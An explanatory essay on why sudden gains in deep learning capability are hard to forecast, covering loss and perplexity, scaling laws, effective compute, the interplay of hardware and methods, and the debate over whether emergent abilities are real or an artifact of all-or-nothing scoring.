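# Why jumps in deep learning capability are hard to predict

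## What is being claimed?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from examples, by adjusting a very large set of numbers, instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built with it. Successive generations of these systems have gained abilities that their makers did not design and often did not foresee, such as adding three-digit numbers, holding a fluent conversation, and most recently settling open problems in mathematics. Some of these abilities appeared with a fairly small increase in the size of the model or the amount of training. Researchers disagree about how well anyone can predict such jumps and why predicting them is hard.

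1. Below some joint level of hardware and software, AI systems did roughly what people designed them to do.
2. Above that level, general training produces abilities that nobody specified, and fast experiments multiply them.
3. No theory derives a model's abilities from its training set-up.
4. So jumps in ability are hard to forecast.

This argument combines claims from several sources. The contrast between designed and undesigned machines comes from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The threshold comes from *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026), the part about fast experiments from *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), and the missing theory from *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues,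 2026). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contains the earliest careful version of the conclusion. Not all of these writers would accept the whole argument. Simon and colleagues accept step 3 as a description of today, but wrote their paper to argue that it will stop being true. Beren discusses what makes larger models work at all, not whether anyone can foresee the results.

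Yudkowsky and Soares give Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as an example of a machine on the near side of the threshold. Its engineers could explain what every number in it meant and predict, with some confidence, what changing that number would do. They would not have included a part without knowing what it was for. The developers of a language model lack this understanding. They write the learning procedure, choose the data, and then test the model to find out what they have made. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "discovered, not designed".

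The word "roughly" in step 1 matters because neural networks that formed their own internal features existed long before there was hardware to make them very useful, and nobody designed those features either. Nguyen's history of the field divides it by ways of building AI, not by amounts of hardware. Symbolic programs followed explicit rules that an engineer could trace, but broke down outside narrow settings. Statistical methods stayed simple enough for mathematicians to analyse. Deep learning lost most of that tractability, and took off once better hardware and large datasets arrived. So the threshold is better read as the point where undesigned behaviour became general enough to matter, not where it began. Beren lists five things that all had to be good enough at the same time before scale brought steady gains: the training objective, the data, the network's architecture, the optimiser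 and the computing infrastructure.

Nguyen describes fast experiments that form a tight loop, in which developers use the same scores to measure a system and to improve it. They can keep any change that raises the score without knowing why it does. Medicine cannot work this way for ethical and practical reasons, and physics and traditional engineering mostly use theory to improve their designs.

### What training does

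A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions or trillions of them. They start out random. Training consists of repeatedly giving the network an example, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A trained model can then state facts that nobody typed in, such as CSET's example that apples grow on trees.

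Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. (A related measure, effective compute, also gives credit for more efficient training methods.)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of data. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't.

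In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that pretraining creates the system, with its "hard-to-predict emergent capabilities", and that the later stages draw out what is already latent in it. He rightly calls this a simplification. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an increasing share of the improvement since January 2025 has come from post-training and from giving models more computation while they work on an answer.

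### Loss

Pretraining has one main score, the loss. Take some text that the model has not seen. For each token, look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next, and compute −ln p. This is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so it works as a measure of surprise. The loss is the mean over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

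Suppose the text has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. The surprises are 0.69 and 1.39, and their mean, the loss, is about 1.04. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.8. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 2.8 options for each token. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

Because loss is an average over everything in the text, a particular ability can change a great deal while the loss barely moves. Imagine that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 0.01 to giving it 0.9. The surprise at that token drops from 4.6 to 0.1. The loss as a whole drops by less than 0.0005. This is the arithmetic behind a comparison that Ganguli and colleagues make with the weather, where the average for a season is much easier to predict than any given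 day. Their best-known case is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. (Whether a jump like this is a real change in the model or a product of how people score it is in dispute, and so is the word "emergent" that often goes with it.)

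### Whether, which and when

The word "unpredictable" can refer to at least three separate questions: whether progress will continue, which abilities will appear, and when they will appear. The evidence is much stronger on some of these questions than on others.

Whether deep learning systems will improve is fairly predictable by the standards of new technology. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating loss to compute, data or model size, have held over several orders of magnitude. Models with lower loss also tend to perform better on average across many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues argue that companies were willing to pay for large models because they could estimate beforehand how much a given outlay would reduce the loss. The trend may not continue, but a forecaster who expects it to is extrapolating from careful measurements.

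It is harder to predict which ability will come next. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he adds that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A language model accepts any input, so even after training has finished, an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. CSET gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which asking a model to work step by step can make it much better at mathematical tasks with no further training. Researchers discovered this on models that already existed. So when a model fails a test for an ability, that generally doesn't prove the model lacks it.

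People can correctly predict which technology will be developed without knowing when. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw before anyone else that nuclear chain reactions were possible and warned the United States about atomic weapons in 1939. He could not have predicted then that the first one would be ready in six years.

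For AI, "when" can mean a calendar date or a level of training. The calendar date depends partly on economics, because somebody has to decide to build and pay for a model of a certain size. CSET rightly separates this from the scientific question of what a model of that size will be able to do, which is hard enough on its own. Looking back over OpenAI's models, Pachocki matches fluent conversation to a log-perplexity of about 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning to 0.91 and groundbreaking mathematics to 0.76, and says it was not at all clear beforehand that the abilities would arrive at those points. In a comment that the blogger Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on this scale. Zvi is wary of relying too heavily on the scale, since it covers only pretraining and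 so misses at least half of what makes models better. He also points out that loss and mathematical ability improved together during years when nearly everything else was improving too.

Step 4 is a claim about which capabilities will appear and when. It would be much weaker as a claim about whether new capabilities will appear at all. Its better defenders hold the first version, and evidence that loss falls smoothly does little to refute that version.

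### Extending a trend and knowing the cause

The argument distinguishes between forecasting by extending a trend and forecasting from an understanding of what causes it. Suppose a pan of water on a steady flame warms by ten degrees a minute, from 20 °C to 80 °C in six minutes. Someone who extends the line will correctly predict 90 °C at seven minutes, but will wrongly predict 120 °C at ten, because the water boils at 100 °C and its temperature stops rising. They could not have learned this from the first six minutes of readings. Someone who knows that water boils when the pressure of its vapour matches that of the surrounding air can predict the temperature at which the rise will stop. They can also predict that it will stop at about 90 °C when 3,000 metres up a mountain, without ever having boiled water there.

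The first forecaster is extrapolating, that is, extending a measured trend without explaining what causes it. The second forecaster's counterpart in deep learning is mechanistic prediction, which would forecast an ability from an account of what a network computes or how training builds it. Step 3 is the claim that nobody can do this in general. It doesn't rule out extrapolation, which has a respectable history. Simon and colleagues class scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which people fitted to measurements and used well before anyone could derive them from deeper principles.

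Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, makes the same division but calls the two kinds deductive and inductive prediction. The paper, from July 2026, tries to explain how AI became a powerful technology without first becoming a mature science. It distinguishes three kinds of rigor, which are clear concepts, established scientific knowledge and reliable performance, and argues that the pursuit of performance has substituted for understanding in deep learning. It places predictability under scientific knowledge, along with reproducibility and explanation. Predictability is a mark of understanding because researchers who say how a system will behave before they run the experiment can be proved wrong. This matters a good deal in deep learning, where several explanations often fit the same behaviour and researchers propose many of them after observing it. A good theory also applies far beyond the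 cases that suggested it. Nguyen's example is gravity, which is the same for an object on the Earth's surface and for the Moon in its orbit.

Judged that way, deep learning has a limited set of regularities: more compute tends to help, models retrained on new data forget old material, and language models repeat passages from their training data. These mostly hold within closely related settings. Nguyen says two frameworks apply more widely. One is the scaling laws, and the other is mathematics that treats the layers of a network as infinitely wide. This simplifies the equations of training enough to show how the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) changes with model size. But no theory predicts when a network will cope with unfamiliar inputs, or provides a dependable test of which inputs are unfamiliar. Practitioners still find many of their settings by search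 and intuition. Both of Nguyen's frameworks also concern the training process. Knowing the learning rate, which is a setting, and the final loss, which is an average, isn't enough to determine whether the finished model will be able to find a flaw in a piece of software.

Jumps in capability are hard to predict even though nothing about a network is hidden. A network is software, so its mathematical description is complete, unlike a physicist's model of a planet, and researchers can record every parameter at every moment of training. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information, and they find this encouraging. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same facts. They argue that knowing the rules by which parameters change is knowledge at the wrong level, just as quantum fields are the wrong level for explaining how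 a car's differential works, even though the gears obey them.

Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called this state of affairs "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in an essay quoted in AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025). Simon and colleagues see a familiar pattern, since steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to motivate it. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the builders of steam engines knew what the piston was for even though they lacked a theory of heat.

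Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, gives what may be a better comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). You can plant a tomato seed, water it, weed around it and get a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works. Wattenberg uses the example to illustrate ignorance, but it also shows that this kind of ignorance need not interfere much with forecasting. Gardeners know what will come up because they have seen it come up before. Developers of a new frontier model can look only at smaller or differently trained models and any trends across them. So step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone. It also requires those trends to fail for the abilities people care about, and researchers have to measure each ability to find out whether the trends fail.

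## Did a joint threshold in hardware and software make AI unpredictable?

The joint threshold in step 1 concerns two things that improved side by side: the machines, and the methods for training models on them. Researchers put both on one scale by using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods:

E = C × A

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and A is a method's efficiency relative to an older reference method. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, A is 2.

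Suppose a task stays out of reach until effective compute rises 50-fold. Making either the hardware or the methods ten times better isn't enough, but doing both brings a 100-fold gain, twice what the task needs. Anyone who had tried the two improvements only separately would have had reason to think the task was hopeless.

That explains how a field can look stuck shortly before it takes off, but not why the takeoff should surprise anybody, because the product of two steady trends is another steady trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown about 5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold a year. Together, these make effective compute grow 10- to 30-fold a year, so a 50-fold gain takes between 14 and 20 months. A forecaster who knew what the task required could predict when it would become possible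 to within a few months. If hardware and software together made AI unpredictable, they must combine in some way that is harder to predict than multiplication.

### Five conditions that can each block the rest

If only the product E matters, hardware and methods are interchangeable, and 50 times better hardware is enough to reach the threshold with no improvement in methods. Beren's five conditions for scaling are stricter, because failing to meet one can cancel the benefit of the others.

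The training objective has to keep rewarding a better model of the data. Next-token prediction does this because the only way to lower the loss is to predict better, whereas a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can classify every one correctly while ignoring most of each picture. The data must contain patterns ranging from common to very rare, so that a larger model always has more to learn. The architecture must be able to express those patterns and carry usable error signals through all its layers as it grows. The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments, has to stay stable over a long run. The infrastructure has to keep many chips working on one calculation, without the small bugs that do little harm to a small model but ruin a large one.

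Suppose a model can be only as good as the worst of the five factors allows. Four of them would support a 1,000-fold gain, but the architecture supports only a 3-fold gain, so the model improves 3-fold and buying more chips changes nothing. If somebody then finds an architecture that supports a 2,000-fold gain, the total gain jumps from 3-fold to 1,000-fold, the limit set by the other four. Scores from earlier years would give no sign of the jump. A joint threshold could therefore produce surprises that would not occur if the five factors were multiplied together.

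Real bottlenecks are less absolute than that. Beren notes that a poorly suited architecture may still improve a little with scale, and presents the account as practitioners' experience more than tested theory. But it explains why researchers didn't discover scaling decades earlier. Although making a network bigger is an obvious thing to try, it would have failed in most set-ups.

Economists have a simpler version of the same idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it misspecified to model capability as algorithm quality multiplied by training compute. It offers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally only while there is enough training compute to use them. Beyond that point, even a large improvement in algorithms adds no capability until compute increases.

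### From slow machines to GPT-3

Early neural networks were partly hardware projects. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) describes the field's history as inseparable from its machines. In the perceptron, one of the first trainable networks, the weights were physical dials turned by motors.

*A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) collects recollections from several people who gave up on neural networks because they lacked computing power. Marvin Minsky, who built a network of 40 artificial neurons in 1951, decided that a large self-organising network was either a bad idea or would need thousands or millions of neurons, which he couldn't afford. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, built a network with fellow students in the early 1980s. It learned a toy logic problem, but on a real problem it ran overnight and then for another day without settling on an answer,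 so they went back to hand-written knowledge. Norvig thinks a modern computer would have finished in about five seconds. Neither man could tell at the time whether the idea was bad or just needed more computing power, and that makes it hard to foresee a jump in capability that comes only past a threshold.

Better methods alone would not have taken researchers in 1989 very far. That year, LeCun's group trained a network to read handwritten digits. It had about 9,760 parameters and took three days to train on a workstation. A 2022 laptop can repeat the run in about 90 seconds. Applying three decades of improved methods to a copy of that network, with the same amount of data, cut its errors by about 60%. Further gains required more data or a larger network than a 1989 workstation could handle.

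People usually date the start of the deep learning boom to 2012, when a University of Toronto team entered a neural network called AlexNet in a yearly contest to label photographs. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces the three things AlexNet needed: a network design, graphics chips and labelled photographs. LeCun had developed the design some 20 years earlier. His 1998 version was much like AlexNet but had 60,000 parameters instead of 60 million. The graphics chips, which made training hundreds of times faster, came from Nvidia, which had opened them to general programming in 2006 with scientific computing in mind. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li began assembling in 2007. She was hardly thinking about neural networks at the time, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea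 for the collection too far.

The scores resemble the bottleneck example. The contest's 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner, and Li began to wonder whether the project had failed. In 2012 AlexNet reached 85%, ten points above the previous year, with an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. Different people had championed each of the three ingredients, and hardly anybody was in a position to see them all converging.

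AlexNet is good evidence for a joint threshold but weak evidence for the abilities in step 2 that nobody specified. Its makers trained it to label photographs, and people were surprised by how well it did that.

GPT-3 is the better example of unspecified abilities, and it depended on one more change of design. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, an architecture in which each token can draw directly on any of the tokens before it. Older language networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) process text one token after another, which makes poor use of parallel hardware. A transformer can train on all the tokens of a passage at once. GPT-3 (2020) was a transformer with 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training, although it had been trained only to predict the next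 token of internet text. So the threshold may be two events, one for performance in 2012 and one for generality in 2020.

### Did the compute come first?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that hardware came first and methods followed: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come". On this view, intelligence comes from simple units and learning rules at a large enough scale. Branwen suspects that older recurrent networks would have worked with enough compute and data, and that the transformer mainly saved money. The 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, credits the progress of deep learning almost entirely to hardware and its better use. Branwen found it painful to reread old papers that had the right idea but lost to minor refinements of standard networks for lack of data and compute.

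Branwen also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who decades earlier extrapolated the falling price of computation and compared it with the computing power of animal brains. By Branwen's account, Moravec predicted that computers cheap enough for insect-level prototypes would arrive in the 2010s, and that the first systems somewhat below human level would be feasible in the 2020s. The extrapolation did respectably well, but "somewhat below human level" is a loose target, and Branwen picked Moravec after the fact from the many people who had offered dates. The forecast also didn't specify which abilities would appear. Branwen knows of nobody who predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's leap would happen where it did.

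The hardware-first explanation omits the time it takes to find a training recipe that works. If engineers in 2008 had received the instructions for a small GPT model, they could perhaps have put together the machines to train it within a year or so. Researchers given today's machines without the instructions might have needed many years to work them out. Neither scenario can be tested, but the second is consistent with Beren's point that most attempts at scaling fail.

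GPT-3 was by far the largest neural network of its time, but it needed only about twice as much compute as an earlier system, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day of work at a million billion operations a second), and OpenAI estimates that AlphaGo Zero took 1,860. Other companies had the hardware, but Branwen thinks they did not believe that using it this way would be worth the money. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and then co-founded OpenAI, has said that once the data and compute were available, the missing piece was conviction. If he is right, the date of the threshold depended on a few people's willingness to spend money on an unpopular idea, and no trend line for chips or algorithms would have included that.

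### How much better methods depend on bigger machines

The product C × A assumes that software and hardware contribute independently. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by examining past improvements one at a time.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months, which comes to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for this gain by removing or replacing one component of a small modern transformer at a time and measuring how much more compute the altered version needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the components they tested gave less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated that the improvements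 they could not test gave less than another 10-fold. At small scale, then, methods had improved less than 100-fold, which is less than 1% of the 22,000-fold estimate.

They looked for it at larger scales. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and plotted the loss of each family against compute. The transformer's loss fell more steeply, so its advantage widened as the target got harder: about 8-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extending the lines to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, they estimated that even an early transformer would need 352 times less compute than an LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which came in with a DeepMind model called Chinchilla in 2022, added another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, they could account for a gain of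 about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of it. (They took the share of the logarithm, since gains multiply.)

These figures rest on a very long extrapolation from tiny models, and small errors in the LSTM's slope would change them substantially. The qualitative result seems more reliable. Most of what people have called algorithmic progress in language modelling brought little benefit without the hardware to exploit it. This is good evidence for a joint threshold, and it counts against the idea that the transformer only saved money. A saving that large affects which models get built at all, because at a 352-fold disadvantage, a result that costs $1 million to reach with a transformer would cost $352 million with an LSTM.

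It also makes effective compute a less reliable measure. Suppose each model in a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, is trained with more compute than the last. Their algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays constant at a factor of two compared with ordinary transformers, and both descriptions are correct. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges a related weakness: effective compute combines progress that lets existing abilities be reached with less compute and progress that makes new abilities possible. It keeps the concept anyway, partly because leading AI companies use it in their planning. The weakness is serious for this argument because the dispute is about new abilities, while A measures how much less compute new methods need to match an old result.

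Gundlach and colleagues think gains that grow with scale can make progress harder to foresee, because a method that looks modest or even harmful in a small trial may turn out to be the important one. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reached a similar view after reviewing the literature and testing several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. In his tests, three improvements that help at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, while other work credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. A commenter on his post raised the strong objection that researchers had first found the three largest advances he discussed, including the transformer, in experiments that would take about an hour on one modern chip, some ten million times smaller than a frontier training run. The commenter added that Josephson tested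 only one scale-dependent method and didn't measure its intended benefit.

The commenter has the stronger argument, at least for loss. A gain that grows regularly with scale appears in small experiments as a steeper line, though researchers need to test at several sizes to see it. The work on LSTMs found the transformer's growing advantage this way, using networks small enough to fit on a phone. Whether a steeper line for loss reveals anything about particular abilities is a separate question.

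### Six hundred experiments a year

Faster hardware also helps researchers learn faster, even if they never train a larger model. If a training run takes 30 days and a researcher needs each result before choosing the next experiment, about 12 runs fit into a year. If the run is 50 times faster, it takes a little over 14 hours, and about 600 fit. Norvig's group abandoned neural networks after a single run that lasted two nights. With 600 attempts, they might well have found out what was wrong.

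At the frontier this speed-up mostly doesn't happen. Developers spend faster hardware on larger models, and a major pretraining run still takes weeks or months. It's the smaller experiments, where people try out new methods, that have become quick and plentiful. (AI systems that run the experiments themselves may shorten the loop further.)

Running more experiments gives forecasters more data points for a trend, but it also gives them more to anticipate. A researcher with 12 runs a year needs a good reason for each, while one with 600 can guess and keep whatever works. If one experiment in ten yields a 2% improvement, 12 runs yield about one improvement a year, while 600 yield 60, which multiply to a factor of 3.3. A forecaster at the start of the year would have to anticipate a chain of choices in which each depends on the result of the one before.

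Even a full record of the individual gains would not be enough to predict the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the components they tested, the gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold, but multiplying the separately measured gains gave 21.7-fold. Improvements overlap, and no theory predicts by how much. Nguyen adds that AI researchers make the things they study. A fast-moving laboratory replaces its models before anyone has explained them, while physicists can study the same planets for as long as a theory takes to develop.

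Nate Soares regards this as the loss of a science. He argues that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition but failed, and that most of their successors train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without trying to understand minds. He excepts the people who study the insides of trained models.

One commenter on Soares's essay compared its argument to saying that aerodynamics stopped being a science when people started building planes. Another found it odd to call the field less scientific now that it has actual machine intelligence to examine, when earlier theories of mind rose and fell largely with the status of their authors. A third pointed out that the search for a theory of thought had produced lasting results, including Boole's algebra, Turing's work on computation and the discovery of neurons. Others listed existing theoretical work on deep learning.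 A colleague who had talked to Soares replied that he wasn't claiming zero understanding. Soares's test was whether anyone had predicted a new system's specific capabilities, or had learned enough from a trained network to write a better algorithm by hand, and he thought nobody had. On this view, modern AI is less like chemistry than like ancient cooking and medicine, which had recipes that worked.

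The test is fair, and it supports step 3. The historical contrast is weaker. By Soares's own account, the old science of cognition never succeeded, so it could not have predicted the abilities of machines like today's either. The field gave up its ambition to explain minds, but that ambition had not helped forecasters in 1985.

### Was AI predictable before?

Many AI forecasts were terrible even before the threshold was crossed, though they should have been good if crossing it made AI unpredictable. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

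A field's progress can be hard to predict even when its machines are predictable. Deep Blue's engineers could predict the effect of changing one of its numbers, but the field as a whole was wrong by 29 years about when such a machine would exist. Step 1 is about machines and holds up fairly well for them, but it would be false as a description of how well people foresaw the progress of AI.

Even early machines sometimes behaved in ways that nobody had specified. In 1951, about six decades before AlexNet, Minsky designed a network of 40 vacuum-tube neurons to imitate one rat finding its way through a maze. Because of a wiring accident, several simulated rats could run at once, and when one found a good path, the others tended to follow it. Minsky and his colleagues stopped work for a while to watch this charming behaviour, though it had no important consequences.

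The kind of mistake people made did change, however. Simon and Newell named an ability that engineers could set out to build, and they got the date wrong. Progress on such targets could be quite regular once it was under way. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises a survey by Katja Grace of progress in chess, Go and several other computing problems. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, and that the improvement followed fairly smooth curves over the years. The trend in loss also continued smoothly with GPT-3, but people failed to foresee which things the model could do. OpenAI had not set out to build in the ability to learn a task from a few examples, so the mistake wasn't about when that ability would arrive.

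The joint threshold in hardware and software added a new kind of unpredictability to a field that was already hard to predict. Before 2012, people were typically disappointed because a promised ability failed to appear. They still get dates wrong, but since 2020 the typical surprise has been an ability that nobody had promised.

### Can anyone locate the threshold beforehand?

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, uses two analogies to show how a smooth increase can have an abrupt result. The first is nuclear fission, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons and a factor of 0.99 dies out within 1,000 generations. With a factor of 1.01, it has about 21 million neutrons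 by then. Adding a little more uranium moves the factor smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, and the physics is the same at both values.

Nuclear criticality is a good example of a threshold effect, but it also shows that thresholds can be predicted. Physicists knew that a chain reaction would sustain itself once the neutron multiplication factor reached exactly one. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor layer by layer in 1942, counted neutrons as it grew, and used their theory to work out beforehand which layer would make it critical. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI has no comparable theory, and that nobody knows where its thresholds are or how close current systems are to them.

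Yudkowsky and Soares also draw an analogy with the brain. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the most visible difference is that ours are three or four times larger. Our brains grew in small steps, yet only humans have been to the moon. Perhaps language made the difference, or abstract thought, or a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough before they could combine. The last possibility is Beren's account of scaling applied to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares think long-term memory and continuous learning might be missing pieces of this sort for AI. They concede that the human thresholds may not apply to AI systems, which had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning.

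Parameter counts give a rough check on the size argument. If an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right, OpenAI's largest models grew more than a thousandfold in four years. That is equivalent to repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzees to people five or six times. Each increase brought improvements, but none obviously produced a gap as wide as the one between chimpanzees and people. However, parameters are a crude stand-in for brain size, and there might still be a threshold at a larger size.

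AI Impacts, a research group, raised more systematic doubts in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which predates GPT-3. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The group measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years are rare in any technology, and the group had verified only about five. It found no convincing reason to expect one near AGI, but considered the question open.

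Its reply about brains is that evolution was not selecting for physics or engineering, so the gap between us and chimpanzees in those subjects may show only that nothing had previously driven improvement in them. Human success may also come more from groups sharing inventions than from individual brains. And if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers should already be using as much of it as they can, which would leave no sudden jump to come. This last reply now looks weak, because OpenAI made its language model 117 times larger in a little over a year, using compute that others could have bought but hadn't.

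Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are measuring different things. AI Impacts deliberately leaves out cases where a measure goes from zero to something, because its method would count the first item of any new kind as an infinite jump. An ability that small models lack and large ones have is very nearly such a case. AI Impacts replies that if such a beginning mattered, some broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump as well. That may be right about the economy, but there could still be a great many surprises in individual tasks.

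AI Impacts also has an argument about payoffs that depends on foresight. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would invest heavily in reaching that speed, and the price would rise with performance, so buyers would not suddenly get much more for their money. This assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. Developers can't direct money towards an ability nobody has anticipated, or stop just short of it to take precautions.

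## Are sudden abilities real when training loss falls smoothly?

The dispute over whether jumps in capability are real grew out of a definition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They looked through earlier experiments on several companies' models for tasks on which the score stays near random guessing while training compute grows, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and then climbs well above it. A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat part of such a curve would miss the later rise.

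The table lists some of their tasks, with the scale at which scores left chance.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
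| Mathematics word problems, answered step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The scale at which an ability appears depends on the model as well as the task. GPT-3 began to succeed at arithmetic with 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA needed 68 billion for the same tasks. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds.

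The last row shows how easily people misread a flat curve. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context. Its makers plausibly suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But more scale turned out to be enough, because PaLM kept GPT-3's general design and its score rose sharply between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters.

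### What all-or-nothing scoring does

Wei and colleagues themselves suspected that scoring contributed to the jumps, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer hides partial progress. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores had not improved. They thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because some occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

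In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. Their argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p that a model gives to the correct token is e raised to minus the loss at that token, so p rises smoothly too. If an answer has m tokens and the test requires all of them to be right, then (treating the tokens as independent):

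score ≈ pᵐ = e^(−m × loss)

The same arithmetic applies to a task with many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and testers count it as done only when every step is right:

| Accuracy on each step | Surprise per step (−ln p) | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 67% |

The surprise per step falls steadily, by at least half from each row to the next. But the last column alone shows a model that almost never succeeds turning into one that succeeds two times in three. In a small test, the first model would seem to lack the ability entirely, because a model with a 1% success rate will more often than not get none of 50 problems right.

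Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they marked each answer as simply right or wrong, the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then took the same answers and counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each one. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size. A larger set of test problems also revealed that even the smallest model did better than chance under right-or-wrong marking. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. (With only four sizes, and a 26-fold gap between the largest two, "steadily" means that a few points lie on a plausible curve.)

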